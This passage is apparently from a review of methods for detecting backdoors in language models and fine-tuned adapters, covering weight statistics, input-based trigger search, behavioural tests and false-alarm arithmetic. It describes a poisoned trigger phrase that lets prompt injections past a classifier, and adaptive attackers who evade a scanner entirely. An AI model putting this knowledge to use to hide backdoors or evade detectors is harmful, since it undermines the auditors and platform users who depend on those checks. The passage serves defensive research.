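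Khilar rescales each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models, which works in the same way and removed both false alarms. The rescaling also roughly halved the score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate, from 23 to 11 times the threshold. A mismatch can therefore make a detector's results look clearer than they are, as well as cause false alarms.

Finding no false alarms among six models is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and the test covered only a few training recipes. Models on a public platform come from thousands of developers, who use different data, learning rates and training lengths. The weight threshold that Lelle set for adapters of rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. But an adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a defender can set a threshold for each rank.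 The random seed's effect on the weights, which was the main difficulty at 7 billion parameters, is harder to handle because the file doesn't reveal it.

A detector that examines inputs can work without comparing different models. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study models that fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Their detector searches the prompt for a word that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it. They set the threshold separately for each suspect model, using clean prompts. Averaged over tests with two attacks and four models, the detector caught 99.3% of triggered inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones.

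That 5% is a share of prompts, so it isn't comparable with the scanner's result on 13 clean models. If an inspector rejected any model that produced a flag, a clean model would have a 99.4% chance of being rejected within 100 independent prompts. Rare triggers also make most flags false, as rare backdoors do on a platform. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, only about 1 flag in 500 is correct.

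### Missed backdoors and lucky detections

Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts various phrases in front of prompt injections and checks whether any phrase gets them past the classifier much more often than the average phrase does. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this behavioural test used no phrases that resembled the trigger and missed six poisoned adapters, all of which the weight statistic caught. At 7 billion parameters, the weight statistic was close to guessing, but the behavioural test, now including phrases that partly resembled the trigger, flagged every poisoned adapter it was tried on. The larger model's backdoors therefore look better hidden than the smaller model's when judged by the weight statistic, but worse hidden when judged by the behavioural test.

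The six missed adapters also had weak backdoors. They came from groups in which the trigger worked, on average, no more than 56% of the time. The same detector will therefore tend to have a lower detection rate on a benchmark with many weak backdoors than on one with only strong backdoors.

A detector can also succeed by luck. Lelle's trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an internet standard. The Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC", so phrases without it made a hard test. The Llama model learned from the same training data to respond to "per" at the beginning of a prompt. Nine of the 25 phrases in the same test happened to begin with that token, including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which let 85% to 90% of injections through on the two adapters with strong backdoors. The test worked very well on Llama only because of this overlap. The behavioural threshold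 also seemed to carry over from Qwen's smaller model to the larger one and to Llama without adjustment, but for false alarms the evidence is one clean adapter for each.

High detection rates on known attacks are a poor predictor of how well a detector works when an attacker adapts. Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector works for every combination of data and attack. The defences that Tajalli and colleagues tested gave different results on the same backdoors. Khilar's statistic recovered nothing from eight models whose attacker knew how the statistic worked.

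In each of those eight models, a token from the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the groups of weight matrices that the statistic examines, but another token scored higher in a different group. Reporting the top token from every group would have given an auditor about ten candidates, including part of the real trigger. Khilar hasn't measured how many clean models would look suspicious under that rule.
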